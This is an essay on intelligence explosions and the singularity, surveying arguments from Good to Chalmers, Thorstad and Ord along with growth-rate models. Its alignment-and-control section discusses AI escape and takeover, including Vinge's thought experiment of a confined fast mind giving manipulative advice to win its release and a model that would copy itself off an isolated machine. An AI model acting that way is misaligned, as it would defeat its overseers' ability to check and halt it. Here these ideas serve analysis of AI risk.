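# Intelligence explosions and whether a human-made singularity could be controlled

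## What are a singularity and an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because each machine helps to design a better one. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or builds an improved successor, which then does the same. The technological singularity is a broader and less precise idea. Most writers use the term for a transition in which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast or too strange for people to predict. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time, but an intelligence explosion would not require intelligence to become infinite.

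People would start a singularity or an intelligence explosion by building the first machine able to take over the design work. The worry about whether they could then stay in charge is older than either term. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", a passage that *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes as an early warning. Turing was not confident that this would last. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, records that he also said that year that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

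### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The term "intelligence explosion" and the standard argument for it come from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing in the Second World War. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who designed it, and should be able to produce something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out this inference premise by premise. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would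 be the last invention people ever needed to make.

Good made that last claim on the condition that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage often drop these words. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the quotation just before them. The filmmaker James Barrat restores them and, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reads them as an admission that people would not know how to control such a machine and would have to learn how from the machine itself.

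If that reading is right, the condition is close to circular. People could rely on the machine's instructions only if it were already honest and cooperative, which is a good part of what the instructions were meant to achieve. The condition also applies to the first machine, and the passage doesn't explain why the machines that machine goes on to design would be docile too.

One argument that machines will pass the human level rests on cost estimates that Good offered as guesses. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. Good (1962) had sketched the same progression a few years earlier, supposing that engineers who could match the latent intelligence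 of a small lizard could match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. He also changed his mind about the consequences. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

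### One word, three ideas

Good did not call any of this a singularity. The word had appeared in print in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the word famous with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

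Vinge argued from an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the real world. People can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far ahead of people as people are of animals, and they would work on creating even more intelligent minds, among other things. Vinge called the result a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He had already met this difficulty as a novelist, because writers who extrapolated carefully now ran into an "opaque wall across the future".

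Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants estimated that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. In that case, the computers of the time could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If the minority was right, or if the philosophical objections to machine thought were sound, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway growth in machine intelligence.

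The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses the word differently. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extended historical trends to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he reaffirmed both dates in 2024. In his view, the pace of information technology grows exponentially, while people intuitively expect the future to resemble the recent past. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of his position, the last 200 years brought more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them.

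Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, separated three ideas that people often conflate under the word "singularity", and his division is still used. Kurzweil's idea, accelerating change, is that technology helps produce more technology, so change speeds up. Vinge's idea, the event horizon, is that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind, so people cannot predict what follows their arrival. Good's idea, the intelligence explosion, is a feedback loop in which greater intelligence is used to produce still greater intelligence. The modest forms of these ideas support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, someone who extrapolates a smooth curve to predict the year 2099 assumes that the future is predictable, which contradicts the strong event horizon claim, and that the arrival of faster minds will not change the curve, which contradicts the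 strong intelligence explosion claim.

The strong horizon claim is the least convincing of these. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. To know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. But a spectator who cannot predict any of its moves can still be very confident that it will beat an amateur. Similarly, someone who knows what a superior mind is trying to achieve may be able to predict the outcome of its actions without predicting the actions themselves. Hopes of controlling a superintelligence depend on this, because if nothing could be known about what lies beyond the horizon, there would be no reason to choose one precaution over another.

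The strong explosion claim depends on whether each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission triggers more than one further fission on average. Good's argument includes no estimate of how many improvements each one leads to, and a loop of improvements could continue for years without exploding if each one made the next harder to find.

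Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", but he also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. His claim is about accelerating change, and it could be true even if no intelligence explosion is under way.

### Routes that do not begin with AI

Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence, and building intelligent computers was only one of them. Large computer networks, together with their users, might come to act as a superhuman intelligence. Connections between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought enhancing people would very likely be easier than building minds from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems.

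Another possibility is brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. A copy of a good engineer would be no more intelligent than the engineer, but its owners could duplicate it and run it faster as chips improved, and the duplicates could work on better emulations. *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a future society based on this premise.

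Vinge had hoped that these human routes would be safer, but reported that he could not say they were. One of his readers pointed out that enhanced individuals would make a sinister elite. People have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one.

### How people make an AI model

The AI route has had most of the attention since, and understanding how AI could improve AI requires knowing what an AI model consists of. A current model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. In 1960, IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned simple visual patterns, and according to Barrat, Good's reading about neural networks led him to write the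 1965 paper.

To make a model, researchers first choose the algorithms, meaning the structure of the network and the procedure for adjusting its weights. They then collect enormous amounts of data, mostly text, computer code and images, and train the network on it. A language model's weights start as random numbers. The network predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Developers then train the model further by giving it tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and reinforcing behaviour that a human rater or an automatic check scores well. They test the result for ability and for dangerous behaviour, and either release it or go back a step.

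Nobody writes a model's finished weights by hand, and nobody can simply read from them what the model will do. Tests show how a model tends to behave in situations like the tested ones, so Barrat's conclusion that such systems can never be verifiably safe is too strong as a claim about evidence. But tests are a much poorer guide to situations that nobody tried.

An AI can help at any of these steps. It can write training code, propose a change to an algorithm and run a small trial of it, produce or filter data, score the answers of a model in training, or devise new tests. It usually contributes to a successor, which has its own weights and needs its own training run, rather than rewriting itself. The time one trip around this loop takes, called the generation time, depends on what the AI is improving. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes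 feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. AI will probably automate the software loop first. That loop has the shortest delays, because its slow step is training a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires new factories. A software intelligence explosion would be one driven only by better algorithms and training methods, with the stock of chips held fixed.

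AI that helps with some steps of developing its successor is still a long way from doing all of them itself. The AI company Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, as quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (October 2026). The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, compares this process to a family line in which each child produces the next, and raises the problem that somebody has to decide what counts as "better". If developers leave that decision to the machines too, and each generation revises the standard, descendants a few generations on may differ greatly from the first.

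### Alignment and control

Alignment or control could keep such a process on a course people want. Alignment means that an AI pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Control means that people can still choose the direction of the process and halt or reverse it.

Alignment and control can each exist without the other. Suppose a city hands its power grid to an AI that pursues exactly what the city's engineers want, and over twenty years the engineers forget how to run the grid themselves. The AI is aligned, but the city could not take the grid back if it changed its mind. Now suppose a model would copy itself to outside computers if it could, but it runs on an isolated machine where a person checks every output and can cut the power. People control that model, although it is not aligned. The city is in trouble if the engineers' wishes were mistaken or the AI's aims drift, and the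 isolated model becomes dangerous once it is clever enough to get past the checks. Corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, would connect alignment and control, because a corrigible system would help keep people in control of it.

Control comes at three levels, and early writers considered all three. People can set a machine's goals before the process starts. According to Muehlhauser, Good was linked to the need for human-friendly goals as early as 1959. Vinge doubted that built-in rules would work in practice, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. But he thought the starting point could still matter, because people initiate the process and small actions can have very large effects, though it may not be clear which action is the right one.

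People can also try to steer the process while it runs, by inspecting each new system, correcting it and limiting what it can touch. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge answered by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One of the masters' days would give the prisoner more than 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. A mind that was better in quality as well as faster would be even harder to hold, just as a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would still not arrive at human insight. The thought experiment assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and that the jailers keep acting on its advice, and a machine's designers may be able to influence both.

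The last level is stopping, which Turing suggested. Vinge expected this to fail for political reasons, because the military and economic advantage of each advance is so large that a country which banned the work would only ensure that someone else got there first. Zittrain told the Harvard Gazette that mechanisms for reversing course might well exist, but that people might be unwilling to use them because the benefits of cheap superintelligence would be hard to give up. He added that a superintelligence would, by definition, be able to outfox people, but he also gave the sceptics' reply that an argument which succeeds by definition may have assumed its conclusion.

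## Does it follow that machines would keep building better machines?

In a single sentence, Good went from a machine that designs better than people do to an "intelligence explosion." That step assumes several claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated them, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose which claim to deny.

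Chalmers works with three levels. AI, in his sense, is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
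3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so his conclusion is much more modest than those of some other writers, who have in mind explosions lasting days or weeks.

Chalmers also adds "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that keeps an intelligent system, human or machine, from using its ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are wars, shortages of energy or money, unwillingness and an effective ban. The clause covers only obstacles to using the ability, because if it covered everything that might prevent AI++, the argument would be true but empty. If the ability itself runs out, a premise is false. Chalmers thought that unwillingness and active prevention were the most likely defeaters. But when he raised the subject at West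 Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to prevent AI, for much the same reason that Vinge gave.

### Getting past the human level

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain is a physical machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would do what the brain does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should be able to produce it faster.

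Some philosophers and scientists deny that a computer could match a mind, but Chalmers thinks most of their objections don't undermine the argument. For example, the physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm reproduces. Even if he is right, engineers could build a machine that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle holds that a perfect simulation of a brain might lack a mind. But a machine that behaved like a superintelligence without having a mind would change the world just as much, so Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour alone.

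Moving from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Some methods aren't extendible. Getting better at reproduction doesn't give parents more intelligent children, and making a brain emulation more faithful doesn't make it smarter than the brain it copies. Machine learning does seem to qualify, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. When Chalmers wrote in 2010, nobody knew which method would get furthest. The field has since settled on machine learning, which makes this premise easier to accept now.

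You could still object that human intelligence is at the top of what is possible, or on a local peak with no easy way up. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently hit the upper limit. Chess is a narrow test of the idea, but engines passed the best human players and kept improving. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that they may be able to keep improving as computing power grows by many more orders of magnitude.

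### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by induction. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are, and that it is also 10% better at designing intelligent machines. If this machine is the best that people can build, it should be able to build one 10% more intelligent than itself. Each successor can repeat the step. After 49 generations, the machines would be more than 100 times as intelligent as people, and at one generation a year this would still count as "within decades".

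The argument works only if each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in design ability. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising place for an opponent to attack, though none of the 26 commentaries he later replied to concentrated on it. Suppose instead that the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Machines could then keep building better machines forever without getting more than about 21% above the human level, so they would never produce a superintelligence.

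In a more drastic failure, machines could build only machines simpler than themselves. The mathematician John von Neumann thought this would happen below a "critical size", and that above it the process could become explosive if someone arranged it properly (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). He never defined the size precisely, but he was sure it had to do with a machine's ability to reproduce itself. Chalmers calls starting below such a threshold a failure of takeoff, and thinks people are probably above it for at least some abilities, such as programming.

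He offers little evidence for proportionality. He points out that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer while an average person designs nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most detailed philosophical attack on the argument, Thorstad (2024) finds two faults with this example. It samples one moment at the very start of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that returns stay high over a long run of improvements. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it isn't obvious that the machines Turing designed could design anything.

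Thorstad is right about the example, but Chalmers can rely instead on a much weaker version of the thesis. It applies only to some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. However, nobody has shown that such a type exists.

Another objection is that the argument never defines intelligence. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, reporting on a talk by Chalmers for the think tank IEET's website, objected that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define the three levels, but it assumes that people, mice and machines can be placed on a single scale. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument that doesn't need such a scale. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can write systems that program better still. It also requires that ability to correlate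 with something people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

This version is easier to believe, but it could fail in another way. Programming ability might explode while the ability to make peace or run a laboratory barely improved. Chalmers answers that a superb designer doesn't need these abilities itself if it can build other systems that have them, though he accepts that how strongly design ability is connected to the others is an open question.

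### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the dispute into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad sets it out:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit.

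The outcome depends on how the two quantities change as intelligence, I, goes up. Suppose that optimisation power grows in step with I, because the machine does the design work. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with I, the two cancel and growth is only linear. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that every gain makes the next one easier. On his model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousandfold just before month 18 and goes to infinity at month 18. (The figures come out this way if I starts at 1 and people keep contributing as much effort as the machine did at the start, which makes the growth rate proportional to (1 + I) × I.)

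Bostrom based the falling recalcitrance on Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in capacity about every two years. He supposed that capacity, with software advances included, had been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would imply recalcitrance of 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort was nowhere near constant, since by one economic estimate each dollar or hour of chip research achieved about one-eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that computers became twice as intelligent whenever their chips became twice as powerful, and with the history corrected, recalcitrance was rising.

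This removes Bostrom's evidence for hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in finite time. It doesn't refute the formula, which is compatible with any pattern of returns. Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as the possibility that AI is one clever software insight away from superintelligence. Thorstad fairly objects that this restates the hope of an explosion without adding evidence for it.

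In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky looked to biology for evidence about a disputed quantity he called the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using its ability to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced the difference in a few million years, apparently without needing ever stronger selection for each further step. Yet people can do far more than chimpanzees can. This suggests that returns to better brain design don't fall off sharply just below the human level. It is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, and some of the difference in ability between the species comes from accumulated culture, which individual brains didn't design.

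### Harder ideas and slow parts

Thorstad also raises objections that would apply to any version of the argument. One is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. He compares it to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, where the fish left over are deeper and warier than the first ones caught. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't solve this problem, because the easier discoveries would already have been made.

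Almost everyone who models an explosion accepts that ideas get harder to find, and the models of explosive growth that Thorstad himself cites already assume it. But in an intelligence explosion, each improved machine adds to the supply of researchers. Growth accelerates if that supply grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows if it doesn't. The objection therefore shows that an explosion isn't guaranteed, and we would have to measure the two rates to know whether to expect one.

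Bottlenecks are another reason for doubt. If a process has ten steps of equal length and nine become instantaneous, the process is only ten times faster. Designing AI includes slow steps such as building factories and supplying electricity, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong argument against an explosion that takes days, but a weaker one against Chalmers, who allows decades, because slow steps delay each new machine without necessarily making it a smaller improvement on the last.

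Physical limits would also end any such process sooner or later, though they only block Chalmers's conclusion if they lie below AI++.

Thorstad argues, finally, that sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth usually levels off. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 had it reaching infinity in 2026. Asking for more than an extrapolation is reasonable, but some exponential trends last a very long time. In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. That is about a 33-million-fold increase, and it would have been a mistake in 1972 to dismiss a forecast of it as extraordinary.

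### Does the environment set the limit?

François Chollet, a software engineer known for his work on machine learning, objects to the idea that intelligence is a property of a brain or a program. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that a mind can do only what its body, tools, surroundings and culture allow. He says that the human brain is specialised for human life, and that most people with exceptional IQs don't achieve anything exceptional. He also argues that designing an AI takes a whole civilisation, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one engineer could not take over the job.

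Chollet is right that a clever program on an isolated computer would make no progress. But an AI that works for a company can read the libraries, use the tools and build on the culture that made human engineers productive, and its owners can run many copies of it. People have also done a great deal that no ancestral environment prepared them for, so intelligence can't be as narrowly specialised as Chollet's objection requires. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses Chollet's later definition of intelligence, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. That definition doesn't rule out a machine helping to design a more efficient learner.

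The environment matters in another way, which is that a researcher has to wait for experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this to derive a limit on how much faster intelligence can make discovery. Picture a researcher with a pool of ideas to test, of which only a fraction r are any good. Luuk gives each researcher an intelligence score β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher goes straight to the best idea, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that the next test succeeds is then

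π = β + (1 − β)r

and since every test takes equally long, one researcher outpaces another by the ratio of their values of π. With scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and one idea in ten worth having, the better researcher is about 4.8 times faster (0.91 ÷ 0.19). As good ideas become very rare, the advantage rises towards 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or nine times, and it can't go higher however difficult the field is. Luuk's simulations of these two researchers gave advantages of between 1.8 and 8.9 times. In the scenario where each test took a hundred times as long, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the fast one.

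The algebra is correct, but much of the result comes from how Luuk defines the score. A perfect chooser scores 1, so the limit depends on where people are on the scale. If the best human researchers score 0.1, nothing can score more than ten times as high, and if they score 0.001, the limit is a thousand times. We can't tell from the model which is right. The model also assumes that intelligence doesn't affect the pool of ideas or how long a test takes, but scientists are often exceptional because they think of an idea that wasn't in the pool or a quicker way to test it.

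The limit applies to how fast one researcher works compared with another, so it doesn't show that improvement would stop. Luuk accepts that these bottlenecks are much weaker for purely digital work. Research on AI software is mostly digital, although testing ideas by training a new model is still slow and expensive.

### Models that learn from their own output

Language models have no reason to improve if each one only trains on text written by the last, which is how some popular accounts describe recursive self-improvement. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why. A language model is a probability distribution over text, and a successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution can at best become a copy. In practice, the successor learns from a finite sample, so its distribution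 drifts and rare material tends to drop out. Researchers call this decay model collapse.

Mixing in outside data can prevent the decay, even if the outside share shrinks toward zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough. In a simple version of the process, where a fraction α of each generation's training comes from an outside source, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − α each time. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error goes to zero. If they fall faster, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the original error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to correct a stronger claim, that the outside share must always stay above some minimum.

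But a model pulled towards human writing ends up close to it, not beyond it. To get further, the process needs some way to tell a better successor from one that is merely different. The model's own evaluations are a poor guide, because a model that both proposes and judges changes may only be growing more consistent with itself. Experiments with current systems point the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, when a language model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, improvement levels off after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions often make the answers worse.

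The objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to Good's argument, which was about a machine that designs better machines, not one that writes the text they train on. A design loop can use outside checks. A proof checker can reject a bad proof, a test can show that a program fails, and a timed run can show that a new training method is no faster. Zenil and colleagues agree that checks like these offer a way round the limit, and that no human has to carry them out. So the loop should work best where checking is easy and reliable, as in mathematics and programming, and it may stall where nobody can tell quickly whether an answer is good. This makes Chalmers's worry about unconnected abilities more pressing, since the abilities that are easiest to improve are the ones that can be checked automatically.

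### The choice of scale

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. He cites a survey of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, it could grow exponentially only if those resources grew faster than exponentially.

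For chess and Go, this depends on the units. Researchers measure players by their Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the typical ratings for human players below.

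| Player | Elo rating | Strength (beginner = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 1 |
| Mid-level player | 1,600 | 100 |
| Professional | 2,400 | 10,000 |

At each step, the player gains 800 rating points and becomes a hundred times stronger, so the same progress is linear in ratings and exponential in strength. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* similarly points out that if every tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed number of Elo points, it also multiplies strength by a fixed factor. So "merely linear" gains in chess are exponential on a scale that is at least as natural. Thorstad's other examples don't use Elo ratings and need separate arguments.

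Percentage improvements are even less reliable, because the zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Going from 800 to 1,600 is an improvement of 100%, and going from 1,600 to 2,400 is one of 50%, which looks like diminishing returns. If beginners were rated 1,800 instead of 800, the same two steps would be improvements of 44% and 31%.

According to the proportionality thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent is at least 10% better at designing machines. This claim has no definite meaning until someone fixes a scale for each ability, and it can be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. Chalmers saw part of this problem. He admitted that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic one, and he asked readers to keep to measures that fit their intuitions. But we can't tell by intuition whether a professional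 is three times or ten thousand times as good at chess as a beginner.

Sceptics face the same problem. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a relationship in which halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. The relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, and it looks like dependable progress on a graph with logarithmic axes, but the gain looks dreadful for the amount of computing power used. Neither way of looking at it shows how much better the model becomes at designing AI when its error halves.

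Some questions have the same answer on every scale. One is whether each machine can build another that outperforms it, since that depends only on how the machines rank. Another is how many generations and months it takes to get from one particular machine to another. And if a line of machines levels off before it reaches one that could, say, do a year's work for a research laboratory in an afternoon, changing the scale won't alter that. People who argue about an explosion would do better to argue about milestones like that than about percentages.

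Even when a measure of progress reaches infinity, that can be an artefact of the measure chosen. Ord gives the example of the average time a system runs between mistakes. If the system stops making mistakes at a certain kind of task, that average becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches 100%. He thinks the same could happen to the time horizons published by the research organisation METR, which measure the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still be worse than a person at learning something new.

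### Which premises hold up

The premise that people can build human-level AI has good support, because brains exist and nobody has found anything they do that a machine couldn't do in principle. The step from AI to AI+ also has good support, because people know how to extend machine learning, and progress would stop at the human level only if that level were very unusual. For the same reason, an AI+ could probably build at least one machine better than itself.

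The argument for getting from there to AI++ assumes that the gains stay large enough through perhaps dozens of generations. The evidence from Turing covers a single step, and the evidence from evolution stops at the human level. The sceptics' evidence doesn't refute the assumption, because it comes from research done by people whose own abilities weren't improving.

The fact that the process has never happened doesn't settle much either. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that sixty years had passed since Good's paper without any sustained, autonomous self-improvement. That is evidence against the possibility, which Chalmers mentions, that systems well below the human level could start an explosion. It has little bearing on Good's claim, which begins with a machine better than any human designer, because no such machine existed during those years.

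Ord told Wiblin (2026) that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, with some stress on the "probably". More data of the kind we have now may not make anyone much surer because, as Ord shows, once the mathematics allows returns to follow any pattern, you cannot tell from the returns over a finite stretch of progress whether the process will go on to explode.

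## How fast could the improvement loop run?

Machines that can build better machines might far surpass people within weeks, or they might take decades. The pace depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Most of the recent attempts to estimate it start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The equation is part of semi-endogenous growth theory, which helps explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century even though the number of researchers grew exponentially. New ideas were getting harder to find, so it took more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

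Researchers who apply the equation to AI often let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a given stock of chips can do. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The equation is

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way or try the same things, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if it is 0.5, progress is only 41% faster. The exponent β (beta, unrelated to Luuk's intelligence score) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then every time the software doubles in efficiency, the same researchers improve it at half the previous percentage rate.

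Human researchers don't multiply when software improves, so their progress slows unless companies keep hiring. AI researchers do multiply. If AI supplies all the labour and the stock of chips, C, stays fixed, then L = C × A, and a doubling of A also doubles the labour. The extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. As a rate of change, the result is

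dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

where k is a constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If they are equal, the doublings keep coming at the same pace, and if λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes six months:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time to infinity |
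|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.072 | 84 months | never |
| 0 | 1 | 60 months | never |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0.3 | 0.812 | 28 months | 32 months |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real software to reach infinity, since it would hit some limit first. The middle columns matter more in practice. The first thousandfold improvement takes 45 months with a difference of 0.1, which leads to infinity, and 84 months with a difference of −0.1, which doesn't. That is less than a factor of two, and the starting pace can easily matter more. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long.

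Human population and technology may once have formed a loop like this. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population had grown at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology supported more people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, point out that this loop no longer works, because richer countries don't respond to higher output by having more children. Replacing human researchers with machines would bring the loop back, because countries can use higher output to build more machines.

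### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject often express the returns to research as a single number, r, but they don't all define it the same way. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r for the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Under both definitions, growth accelerates when r is above 1, so they are easy to confuse. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, the first r is 1.5 and the second is 1.2.

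Eth and Davidson explain the ratio with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite at month eight. If each takes three times as many, the second takes six papers and three months, and the third takes eighteen papers, which four researchers need four and a half months to write. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

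The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 3 and each doubling takes 66% as long as the last. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the ratio is still 3, but each doubling takes 87% as long. Forethought's scenarios leave out duplication, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With that setting, a ratio of 3 and a first doubling of one month, the next few doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the model reaches infinity in under three months, compared with nearly eight if λ is 0.3.

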